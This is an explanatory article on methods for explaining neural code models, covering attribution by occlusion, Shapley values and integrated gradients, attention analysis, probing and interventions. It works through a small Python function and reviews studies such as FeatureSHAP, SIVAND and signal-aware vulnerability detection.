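# Explaining neural code models: attribution, attention analysis and probing

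## Neural code models and the kinds of explanation offered for them

A neural code model is a neural network trained on source code, usually mixed with ordinary text. Such models flag bugs, describe functions in English, complete half-written lines and write whole programs from an instruction. The term covers both small networks such as CodeBERT, which turns a function into numerical vectors that a classifier can sort, and the large language models behind commercial coding assistants. These models learn their behavior in training instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, but doesn't label what each one does. *TokenScope* (2026) notes that practitioners and researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular token, the word-like unit of text that these models process and generate.

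Researchers have built several kinds of explanation for the outputs of neural code models. These explanations differ in how much access to the model they need and in how much they can establish. The second difference is easy to miss because the results often look alike, with some tokens in a function coloured in.

Three tasks recur in this research. In vulnerability detection, the model estimates the probability that a function contains a security flaw. In summarisation, it turns a function into a sentence describing it, and in generation, it turns an instruction or the beginning of a program into code. What needs explaining depends on the task. A detector returns one number, so researchers can measure how that number changes. A generator may return hundreds of tokens, so researchers have to pick one token to explain or find a way to compare whole outputs.

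### A short program and its structure

This Python function is small enough to take apart by hand:

```
1  def largest(items):
2      best = items[0]
3      for x in items:
4          if x > best:
5              best = x
6      return best
```

It returns the largest item in a list but crashes on an empty list, because line 2 reads an item that does not exist. If an outsider can supply the list, that crash is a small security problem.

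The function has 27 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. Eleven are identifiers, the names a programmer chose. Fifteen are syntactic tokens, which are the keywords, operators and punctuation of the language. The remaining token, `0`, is a literal value.

| Line | Identifiers | Syntactic tokens | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `largest` `items` | `def` `(` `)` `:` | |
| 2 | `best` `items` | `=` `[` `]` | `0` |
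| 3 | `x` `items` | `for` `in` `:` | |
| 4 | `x` `best` | `if` `>` `:` | |
| 5 | `best` `x` | `=` | |
| 6 | `best` | `return` | |

A model's tokeniser may split a single code token, such as `largest`, into two or three pieces. Researchers who want one result per code token usually average over the pieces. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) does this and acknowledges that it can introduce small discrepancies.

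The abstract syntax tree (AST) is the tree a parser builds from a program, showing how its parts nest. Its leaves are the tokens, and its inner nodes are constructs such as loops and assignments. With keywords and punctuation left out, the tree for `largest` looks like this:

```
function definition
├─ name: largest
├─ parameter: items
└─ body
   ├─ assignment
   │  ├─ target: best
   │  └─ element: items, 0
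   ├─ for loop
   │  ├─ target: x
   │  ├─ source: items
   │  └─ body
   │     └─ if statement
   │        ├─ comparison: x, best
   │        └─ body
   │           └─ assignment: best, x
   └─ return: best
```

Researchers measure how closely two tokens are related by counting the steps between them in the tree. The distance from `if` on line 4 to `x` is three, because the path goes up to the if statement, down to the comparison and then down to `x`.

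The difference between a token and a tree node matters for explanation. The `for` on line 3 is both a sequence of three letters and the sign of a loop. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), a study of a small Python model, points out that a model reacting only to the letters and a model representing the loop would behave identically on well-formed code. Their behavior would differ only where the letters appear outside that role, such as in a comment or a text string.

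A data-flow graph records something the tree does not show directly: where each variable's value came from. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* uses two kinds of edge. A ComesFrom edge links a variable to an earlier place that set the same variable. A ComputedFrom edge links a variable to the other variables that went into its new value. With line numbers in brackets, the edges for `largest` are:

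```
ComesFrom                          ComputedFrom
items (2) <- items (1)             best (2) <- items (2)
items (3) <- items (1)             x (3)    <- items (3)
x (4)     <- x (3)                 best (5) <- x (5)
x (5)     <- x (3)
best (4)  <- best (2), best (5)
best (6)  <- best (2), best (5)
```

The returned value of `best` can come from two places, one before the loop and one inside the conditional. Lines 5 and 6 are far apart in the tree but adjacent in the data-flow graph.

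### Inside the network

Most current code models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as:

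```
h'     = h  + Attention(h)
h_next = h' + FeedForward(h')
```

A token's hidden state is the vector the model holds for that token after a given layer. Each head and block adds to this vector, so the final hidden state is the starting vector plus all of their contributions. Researchers can therefore sensibly talk of removing or swapping one component's contribution.

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *t*, the head multiplies *t*'s query with the key of every available token *s*, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and turns the resulting scores into shares that sum to one:

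```
weight(t, s) = softmax over s of ( query_t · key_s / √d )
```

These shares are the attention weights. Suppose the `best` on line 6 can attend to only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head mixes the three value vectors in those proportions. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the 27 code tokens of `largest` produce about 105,000 attention weights, even if each head computes only one weight per pair of tokens.

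The feed-forward block expands each hidden state into a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are often called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers also use sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

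Transformers come in three designs. In an encoder, such as CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, each token can draw on tokens to its left and right, which suits classification. A decoder, such as CodeGen, produces text one token at a time, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Encoder-decoder models, such as CodeT5 and PLBART, use an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output.

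The one-way flow in a decoder limits what anyone can find at a given position. The hidden state of `best` on line 2 cannot contain anything about line 5, where it becomes clear that the variable keeps the highest value so far. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked for such roles in five language models by testing whether hidden states could rank a program above an edited copy in which the variable no longer played its role. At one layer, accuracy was between 0.495 and 0.594 when they read the hidden state at the variable's own name, where guessing gives 0.5, and between 0.790 and 0.915 when they read it at the end of the statement. A researcher who read only the hidden state at the name would have concluded that the models hold almost nothing about the variable's role.

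### Four families of explanation

| Family | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | one input and its output; in some versions also the weights | a score for each token, line or larger part of the input |
| Attention analysis | the attention weights of one or more heads | a map of token-to-token weights, often compared with the AST or data-flow graph |
| Probing | hidden states from many programs, labelled for some property | how well the property can be read off at each layer |
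| Intervention | a running model with editable internals | the change in output after the edit |

Input attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one output. The simplest version deletes one part, such as the `>` on line 4, and measures how much the model's summary changes. More elaborate versions use Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts, or gradients, which require access to the model's weights.

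Attention analysis examines the model's attention weights directly, without deleting anything. A researcher might check whether an attention head links the `best` on line 6 to the `best` on line 5, as the data-flow graph does.

A probe is a small classifier, or a test without a classifier, that checks whether a model's hidden states reveal a property. For example, a probe might check whether a simple classifier can use the hidden states of thousands of variables to identify the ones that keep a running maximum.

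Interventions change the model's internals during a run, and three kinds recur:

- Ablation switches off a component, typically by replacing its output with zero or with its average, and measures what the model can no longer do.
- Activation patching copies a component's saved output from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the behaviour comes along with it.
- Steering adds a direction to the hidden states, meaning a vector along which researchers think some concept varies, in order to push the output towards that concept.

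Patching takes three runs, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. In the example, one would first rename the function to `f`, so that its name doesn't reveal its purpose, then run a summarising model on it and save the internal values. The second run uses a copy of the function with `<` in place of `>`, so that the function returns the smallest item. The third run uses the same copy but overwrites one component's output with its saved value. If the summary switches back from "smallest" to "largest", that component carries information about the comparison, and the model uses it to produce the summary.

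*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) contrasts visualizing attention weights, which shows what the model attended to, with ablating an attention head, which shows what would happen without it. Barez and colleagues likewise place the families of explanation methods on a range from correlational to causal. Evidence at the causal end takes more computation and researcher time, and it often covers only part of the mechanism.

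Terminology varies between authors. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, reserve "explainable" for methods that treat the model as a black box and "interpretable" for methods that examine its internals. Many others use the two words interchangeably.

### How an explanation can mislead

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made when its block letters are thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments could recover the word, but it would be odd to conclude that the pond represents it. Similarly, a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but evidence that the model uses it has to come from an intervention.

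In the variable-role study, Vasson and colleagues trained probes to tell variables with a given role from similar variables without it. Given one of each, the probes scored the right variable higher about 91 per cent of the time, on average, in all five models. The researchers then steered models along role-related directions while the models solved short Python problems. The steering often changed which roles appeared in the generated code, but it frequently broke the program. Among changes that left the program passing its tests, the role-related directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

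The models contain role information, but whether they rely on it remains unclear. The weak steering result doesn't prove that they don't, because the directions may have been the wrong ones, or the models may hold the same information in several places. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about experiments in which erasing information has no effect. Steering can also wrongly suggest reliance, because a large enough push in any direction will change a model's output. This is why the comparison with random directions matters.

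The other distinction is between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computed, and its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. If a summariser describes the example as "returns the largest item" and an attribution map highlights `x > best`, the map will look plausible to a programmer. But the model may have taken its answer from the function's name, in which case the map is unfaithful. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* cites earlier work by Sontakke and colleagues in which models tuned for summarisation relied on function and variable names instead of the code's logic.

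A faithful explanation can also look absurd. If a vulnerability detector reacts to a stray colon, a map highlighting that colon is correct, and it is more useful than a sensible-looking map because it exposes a flaw in the detector.

Faithfulness and plausibility need different tests. Vitale and colleagues added material to prompts without changing the model's output, and checked that their attribution method, FeatureSHAP, gave the added material low scores, which bears on faithfulness. They also surveyed 37 practitioners, who found the explanations meaningful. Practitioners cannot see the model's computation, so their approval is mainly evidence of plausibility, even though the survey also asked about faithfulness.

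### Which models researchers can open

Probing, attention analysis and intervention all need access to a model's internals, so published studies mostly use open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters for download. The models studied range from about 100 million to tens of billions of parameters. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* covers models from 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, most of them built for code. By October 2026 Vasson and colleagues were using general-purpose language models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The number before "B" is the parameter count in billions.

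Even when a model's weights are available, studying its hidden states can take a lot of time and storage. For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), generating text and saving hidden states took weeks to months and filled about three terabytes. The researchers collected all the hidden states from open-weight models they ran themselves, and used models accessed through a company's API only for calibration.

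Closed models return text and, in some cases, limited probabilities for that text. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no closed model that provides its internal states, and they judge mechanistic work on such models impossible for outside researchers. They consider it only "sometimes" possible on open-weight models, because some questions also require the training data or code, and developers often withhold both. Meta's Llama models, for example, are commonly called open source but come with restrictive licences and without training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

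People without access to a proprietary model's internals are left with input-output methods. FeatureSHAP works on such models because it only varies the prompt and compares the answers. Vitale and colleagues contrast it with doCode, ASTrust and CodeQ, three earlier tools for code models that need internal states or the model's confidence in each token.

Michaelov and colleagues raise two problems with closed models that also apply here. Providers can update a model without notice, but an attribution method that compares many answers assumes they all came from the same model. Providers also add hidden instructions, filters and other software around the model, so the scores describe the whole product rather than the network alone. The company can run any of these methods on its model. Everyone else has to reason from open models, which may not work the same way.

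## Scoring each part of the input: occlusion, Shapley values and gradients

The simplest method is to delete one part of the input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Researchers call this occlusion, ablation or leave-one-out. For a vulnerability detector, the measure is the change in the probability the model returns. For generated text, a common measure is the similarity between the new output and the original.

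Take a prompt with three parts:

- A: "Write a function that returns the largest item in a list."
- B: "If the list is empty, return None."
- C: "Log a warning when that happens."

Suppose a model writes one program from the full prompt and another from every smaller selection of parts. Let *v* be each program's similarity to the first one. These figures are invented:

| Parts kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
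|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |

C adds nothing unless A and B are both there. Without B, for instance, "that" has nothing to refer to.

Occlusion compares the full prompt with the three versions that lack one part. Deleting A lowers the result by 0.9, deleting B by 0.4 and deleting C by 0.1. These scores add up to 1.4, although the total to be divided is only 1, because A and B produce some of the result jointly and occlusion counts that portion in both scores. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) proves the point with a smaller case, in which two features that produce 0 alone and 1 together each score 1.

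Redundancy causes the opposite error. A model summarising the function `largest` could infer what the function does from its name or from the comparison on line 4. If either clue is enough, deleting just one leaves the summary unchanged, so both score zero.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes parts in random combinations. It then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that predicts the output from which parts were present. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients are the scores. Copies close to the original input normally count for more in the fit. If all eight selections count equally in the example, the surrogate is:

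```
v ≈ -0.075 + 0.725·A + 0.225·B + 0.025·C
```

Here A, B and C are 1 when the part is present and 0 when it is absent. The surrogate predicts 0.9 for the full prompt, but the true value is 1. Because the surrogate adds up separate contributions, it cannot show that C matters only when A and B are also present. LIME's scores also depend on which copies the researcher samples and how much weight closer copies get.

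### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the parts of the prompt one by one and crediting each with the increase it brings. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

| Order of adding | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
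| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.73** | **0.23** | **0.03** |

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same parts come before part *i*. With *n* parts in all, and *S* standing for any selection that leaves out *i*:

```
φ_i = Σ_S  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
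```

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For A, the four possible selections have shares of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so A's value is 0.6/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.6/6 + 0.9/3, or about 0.73.

This formula is the only one that meets four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The scores must add up to the total, and interchangeable parts must score the same. A part that changes nothing in any selection, called a null player, must score zero. If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs.

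Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on all 2ⁿ selections of tokens, about 134 million for the 27 tokens of `largest`. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. For larger inputs, researchers sample some of the orders or use KernelSHAP, which fits a linear surrogate as LIME does. KernelSHAP weights the copies so that fitting the surrogate to all of them gives the exact Shapley values.

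Language models usually pick words partly at random, so the same selection of input parts can give two different outputs, and the scores may no longer add up to the total. Naudot and colleagues restore the sum by storing the first output for each selection and reusing it, but this makes the model look more predictable than it is.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses Shapley values to score each token in a prompt. It runs every version of the prompt with exactly one token removed, plus a random sample of other token combinations. It compares each answer with the answer to the full prompt by TF-IDF similarity, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. A token's score is the average similarity with the token present minus the average with it absent, then rescaled.

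That difference gives every combination the same weight, so despite the name it is not quite a Shapley value. In the three-part example, running all eight combinations would give 0.725, 0.225 and 0.025 before rescaling, which are the coefficients of the equal-weight surrogate. The gap from the true Shapley values is small here, and it matters less than how few combinations a user can practically run.

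Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether the original words scored higher. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher with TokenSHAP and 0.017 higher with randomly assigned scores. Random scores should produce no gap, so much of TokenSHAP's gap could be due to chance.

### Gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as one input number changes slightly. Gradient methods work on embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token, because tokens themselves are not numbers. The gradient at the actual input can be misleading. If a detector gives a function a probability of being vulnerable that is close to 1, small changes to the embeddings barely change that probability, so even decisive tokens get gradients near zero.

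Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x' + α(x − x') ) / ∂x_i  dα
```

In the formula, *x* is the input, *x'* is the baseline, *f* is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's score is the sum of the scores for each entry in its embedding, and the token scores add up to *f(x)* − *f(x')*. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, each needing one gradient calculation.

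Changing the baseline can change the explanation while the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two numbers, applied to the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each number scores 0.5. From (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both sets of scores are correct, each relative to its own baseline.

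Text has no obvious way to represent a missing token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes three candidate baselines: zeros, the embedding of a mask token and that of a padding token. It leaves the start and end markers unchanged so that they score zero, and notes that scores are reliable only with a suitable baseline. For code, *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) gives a sequence of padding tokens as an example baseline and assigns each token's score to the line containing it.

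The best replacement for a token depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token for a model trained to fill in masked text, because that model learned to treat a mask as missing information. An ordinary left-to-right model has no mask token and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so part of each score may be due to the unfamiliar input. CodeBERT, an encoder, was trained with mask tokens, but only for a minority of the tokens in each example, so a function made entirely of masks is unfamiliar input for it too.

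The practical requirements differ a good deal:

| Method | Access to the model | What stands in for an absent part | Runs needed for *n* parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | outputs | nothing, or a filler token | *n* + 1 |
| LIME | outputs | nothing, or a filler token | one for each sampled copy |
| Exact Shapley values | outputs | nothing, or a filler token | 2ⁿ |
| Sampled Shapley values | outputs | nothing, or a filler token | as many as the user can afford |
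| Integrated gradients | weights and gradients | a baseline embedding | 20 to 300 gradient steps, whatever *n* is |

### Why code is harder to take apart

An English sentence usually stays readable when one word is deleted, but code may no longer parse. For example, deleting the `>` from line 4 of `largest` leaves `if x best:`, which is a syntax error. If the model's output then changes, occlusion cannot show whether the cause was the missing comparison or the broken syntax.

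Deleting whole statements helps only partly. Without line 2, the function still parses, but it uses `best` before giving it a value. Statements in a program depend on one another, so many of the selections that Shapley values require are programs nobody would write. One remedy is to fill each gap with plausible code and average over the results. But as Sarpong and Commey explain for attribution in general, this changes what the scores mean. The scores then reflect what the model predicts on average given the parts that remain, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing a part when the parts are strongly related.

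Sub-word tokens are another problem. If the tokeniser has split `largest`, deleting one piece changes the name instead of removing it. Token-level scores also spread thinly over fragments of words, as Vitale and colleagues show with a programming prompt about vowels. When they score whole requirements instead, a reader can see how much the model relied on the definition of a vowel or the instruction about upper and lower case.

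A generated program consists of many predictions, and attribution tools handle this in different ways. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for a library of attribution methods, fixes a target string and measures how deleting each part of the input changes the probability of the whole string. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, from another library's documentation, computes a separate set of input scores for every output token. It feeds the finished output back to the model and reads off the probability of each token in turn, a technique called teacher forcing.

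Scoring each output token separately is more precise, but 100 output tokens produce 100 maps to read. A single score for the whole output mixes tokens that the prompt determines, such as `>` or `<`, with brackets and colons that would appear anyway. Both methods need the model's probabilities, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes, but these are often unavailable for closed models. The remaining option is to have the model write a new program after each deletion and compare it with the original, as TokenSHAP does.

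### FeatureSHAP step by step

FeatureSHAP adapts TokenSHAP to software engineering by scoring larger parts of the input. Vitale and colleagues released it as a preprint in December 2025. Their 2026 journal version, in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, also compares it directly with TokenSHAP and measures its cost.

The splitter cuts the input into features. For source code, it uses a parser to make the function's header and each top-level statement a separate feature. `largest` would become four features: the header, line 2, the whole loop and the return statement. Because the loop is a single feature, the scores cannot show whether the comparison or the assignment inside it mattered. For written instructions, the splitter is a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which must copy the text exactly. A check confirms that the pieces join to form the original text.

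Using a language model to split the prompt makes the features somewhat unstable. Vitale and colleagues split each prompt ten times and found that the most common split made up 86 per cent of runs on average. All ten runs agreed for at least half of the prompts, but for the least consistent prompt, the most common split appeared only twice. The model's splits were closer to one author's manual divisions than those produced by splitting at sentence ends.

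The modifier deletes the chosen features. The comparator then measures how similar the new output is to the original. For summaries it uses BERTScore, which compares meaning through a language model's embeddings. For programs it uses CodeBLEU, which combines overlapping sequences of tokens with matches in the syntax tree and the data flow. Vitale and colleagues measured similarity rather than whether programs pass tests because two programs can both fail and still be very different.

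Because of that choice, a requirement that controls one critical character can score low. For example, changing `>` to `<` in `largest` reverses what the function does but leaves its data flow and the shape of its syntax tree intact, so CodeBLEU would still rate the two versions as very similar.

The sampling ratio sets how many combinations to run beyond those that leave out a single feature. Vitale and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments, so FeatureSHAP ran only the leave-one-out prompts. Explaining a generated program took seven runs on average, compared with about 142 for TokenSHAP. With GPT-4.1-nano, each explanation took 15 seconds and cost $0.002, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP. But at this setting FeatureSHAP is occlusion on larger pieces with rescaled scores, and it loses the averaging over combinations that makes Shapley values attractive.

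### The injected-noise test

For their check with irrelevant material, Vitale and colleagues inserted either a nonsense sentence, such as a claim about zebras navigating caves by sonar, or a feature taken from a different task in the same benchmark. They kept a case only if the model's output stayed identical, character for character, after the insertion.

They ran the test on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight code model, and on GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. For the borrowed features they added another competitor. GPT-5-mini read the prompt, the output and the list of features, and assigned the scores itself. The table shows the average share of credit that went to the noise, where lower is better:

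| Task and model | FeatureSHAP, nonsense | TokenSHAP, nonsense | FeatureSHAP, borrowed | TokenSHAP, borrowed | GPT-5-mini, borrowed | Cases kept (nonsense / borrowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen 3B | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 245 / 114 |
| Generation, Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 395 / 210 |
| Generation, Qwen 32B | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 341 / 145 |
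| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 127 / 54 |
| Summarisation, Qwen 3B | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 159 / 119 |
| Summarisation, Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 284 / 186 |
| Summarisation, Qwen 32B | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 203 / 143 |
| Summarisation, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 217 / 148 |

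Random scores gave the noise between 0.146 and 0.194, while FeatureSHAP's median was zero in every row. FeatureSHAP beat random scores and TokenSHAP throughout, but its difference from asking GPT-5-mini for scores was not statistically significant for programs written by GPT-4.1-nano (p = 0.868) or summaries written by the 3B Qwen model (p = 0.133). GPT-5-mini also had the lower average for GPT-4.1-nano's summaries, although the case-by-case comparison favoured FeatureSHAP.

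### How much a low noise score proves

When the sampling ratio is zero, the filter that selects the test cases guarantees FeatureSHAP's impressive-looking scores. The filter keeps a case only if the original and noisy prompts gave identical outputs. To score the zebra sentence, FeatureSHAP deletes it and runs the model on what is left, which is the original prompt. The similarity is therefore 1, the highest possible, and the zebra sentence gets the lowest possible score.

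The averages are still slightly above zero, so something must sometimes break this identity. The model's service may not always return the same output for the same input, or the splitter may cut the noisy prompt in a different place. The test shows that these effects are usually small.

TokenSHAP lacks this advantage because it deletes the zebra sentence one token at a time. With only leave-one-out prompts, it never runs the original prompt, and the incomplete sentence left behind can change the output. Some of FeatureSHAP's lead over TokenSHAP may come from this difference rather than better explanations.

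The test would be more demanding with exact Shapley values. Vitale and colleagues mention these and say they excluded inputs with more than 12 features because of the computation required, but the seven runs per explanation are consistent with leave-one-out. With seven genuine features and one piece of noise, an exact calculation compares the output with and without the noise for each of the 128 subsets of genuine features, and the filter determines the result for only one of them.

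In that version, however, a high score would not prove the method wrong. Under the null-player condition, a part must score zero only if it changes nothing in any selection. An instruction such as "implement binary search" might have no effect in a full prompt about text processing but determine the output once the real task description is removed. Its correct Shapley value would then be above zero.

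The filter also favors cases where the model ignored the noise. About 990 code-generation prompts remained after the size limit, and between 54 and 395 of them passed. The test leaves out cases where a stray sentence made the model go wrong, which are the ones where a developer would most want an attribution method to find that sentence.

GPT-5-mini's results point to another weakness in the test. GPT-5-mini never ran the models it was explaining and, as Vitale and colleagues acknowledge, could do well simply by identifying a sentence that looked out of place. So the test cannot distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one. It also doesn't check how a method ranks the genuine features, so a method that gave all the credit to one of them at random would get a perfect noise score. Vitale and colleagues describe low noise scores as necessary but not sufficient. A stronger test would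 also delete the features with high scores and check that the output changes, which is the idea behind a measure called comprehensiveness.

### What the 37 participants judged

The survey's 37 participants came from the researchers' academic network. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight were master's students and seven worked in industry. Each participant rated explanations of six GPT-4.1-nano outputs (three programs and three summaries) on a scale from 1 to 5.

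Vitale and colleagues measured faithfulness by asking participants whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the ones that mattered most to the output. The overall median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but the median for faithfulness was only 3 on the second programming example. Participants saw no random highlights or highlights from a rival method, so it is unclear how much of their approval was specific to FeatureSHAP rather than a response to any tidy highlighting.

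In one example, the model summarised a function called `create_instance` as creating a compute instance and waiting for the operation to complete. The header, which contains the function's name, received 45.53 per cent of the credit, and a line that stores the operation's name received none. Those scores would fit a model that takes much of its summary from the name, and they would also look right to a programmer who reads the name first.

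Some participants used the scores to look for problems. One planned to rewrite a prompt after seeing that the model had put little weight on an instruction about regular expressions. Another worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook the requirements without highlights.

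## Finding the smallest input that keeps or changes a prediction

When a method scores every token, the reader has to decide which scores are high enough to matter. Reduction methods avoid this by returning a fragment of the program that is enough for the model to make the same prediction, and counterfactual methods avoid it by returning an edit that changes the prediction. Most tests of these methods on code date from 2020 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's coding assistants.

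### Deleting until the prediction breaks

Delta debugging began as a way to shrink bug reports for the Mozilla browser, by deleting parts of a long web page for as long as the page still caused the crash. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied it to neural code models with a tool called SIVAND. Their condition for keeping a deletion is that the model's prediction stays the same:

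1. Cut the program into *n* pieces, starting with two.
2. Run the model on each piece alone. If one piece gives the original prediction, discard the rest and return to step 1.
3. If none does, run the model on the program minus each piece in turn. If one of these versions gives the original prediction, continue with that version and *n* − 1 pieces, but never fewer than two.
4. If that fails too, double *n*. Stop once the pieces are single tokens and no token can go.

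Take method-name prediction, in which a model sees a function with its name hidden and has to supply one. Suppose a model answers `max` for the function `largest`. To keep the example short, the search below cuts whole lines first and then tokens. All the answers are invented:

| Code left | Model's answers | Code kept |
|---|---|---|
| lines 1–6 | `first` for lines 1–3, `max` for lines 4–6 | lines 4–6 |
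| lines 4–6 | `max` for line 4 alone | line 4 |
| `if x > best :` | `check` for `if x`, `max` for `> best :` | `> best :` |
| `> best :` | `max` for `> best`, other names for every other part | `> best` |
| `> best` | other names for `>` alone and `best` alone | `> best` (stop) |

Two of the 27 tokens remain. The result is "1-minimal", meaning that deleting any single remaining token changes the prediction. It may not be the shortest fragment or the only one. The search ended on line 4 without trying line 6, and `return best` might also have produced `max`.

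Rabin and colleagues ran SIVAND on four networks. For Code2Vec and Code2Seq, which name Java methods, it deleted an average of 62 and 61 per cent of the removable tokens without changing correct predictions. For a recurrent network and a small transformer, trained to find wrongly used variables in Python functions, it deleted 94 and 89 per cent. SIVAND had to keep every variable in the Python task because each was a possible answer, so these two models made the same predictions from little besides the variables. The percentages were similar for wrong predictions.

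In one case, Code2Vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. The model's confidence was still 0.99 after SIVAND shortened `super`, which indicates that the method overrides an inherited one, to `s`. Confidence fell to 0.62 once SIVAND had also deleted the name of the call that sets up the screen, but the model still predicted `onCreate`. By the end, the only clue left in the body was a call to another method named `onCreate`, and confidence was 0.79.

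Such a shortcut can still be a sensible clue that a programmer might cite. In a function that used the variable `mtime` where `name` belonged, the recurrent network needed the code around the wrong use, while the transformer needed a later line that assigned `mtime` a value. That line is suspicious because the function had already used the variable.

The explanation also depends on what the search can delete. For a Java method that Code2Vec correctly named `main`, deleting whole syntax-tree nodes left only a header with a parameter called `args`, while deleting single characters left a call to something named `Main`. Rabin and colleagues treat the two results as complementary, but a user who ran only one version would miss the other clue.

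SIVAND is also slow on models that accept only code that parses. It built about 350 candidates per Java method, about 37 of them valid, and took 106 seconds on average with Code2Vec. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2022) uses the language's grammar to guide deletions, so every candidate is valid, and reports better results than the original search.

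### Checking whether the bug survives

For a vulnerability detector, researchers can check whether the reduced program still contains the vulnerability. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) call a detector signal-aware if it picks up the actual flaw rather than a pattern that happens to accompany flaws in the data. They shrink each program that the detector correctly flags, accepting only versions that compile and contain no new bug. They then use Infer, a conventional bug-finding tool, to help check whether the original bug is still there.

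The ordinary measure, recall, is the share of vulnerable programs that the detector flags. Signal-aware recall counts a program only if its reduced version also keeps the bug:

```
recall              = flagged / all vulnerable programs
signal-aware recall = flagged, and bug survives reduction / all vulnerable programs
```

Suneja and colleagues tested three types of network: a convolutional network (CNN), which treats code like an image; a recurrent network (RNN), which reads it as a sequence; and a graph network (GNN), which works on a graph of the program. Each cell gives recall, then signal-aware recall, in per cent:

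| Test programs | CNN | RNN | GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic, one bug type) | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet (synthetic, many bug types) | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
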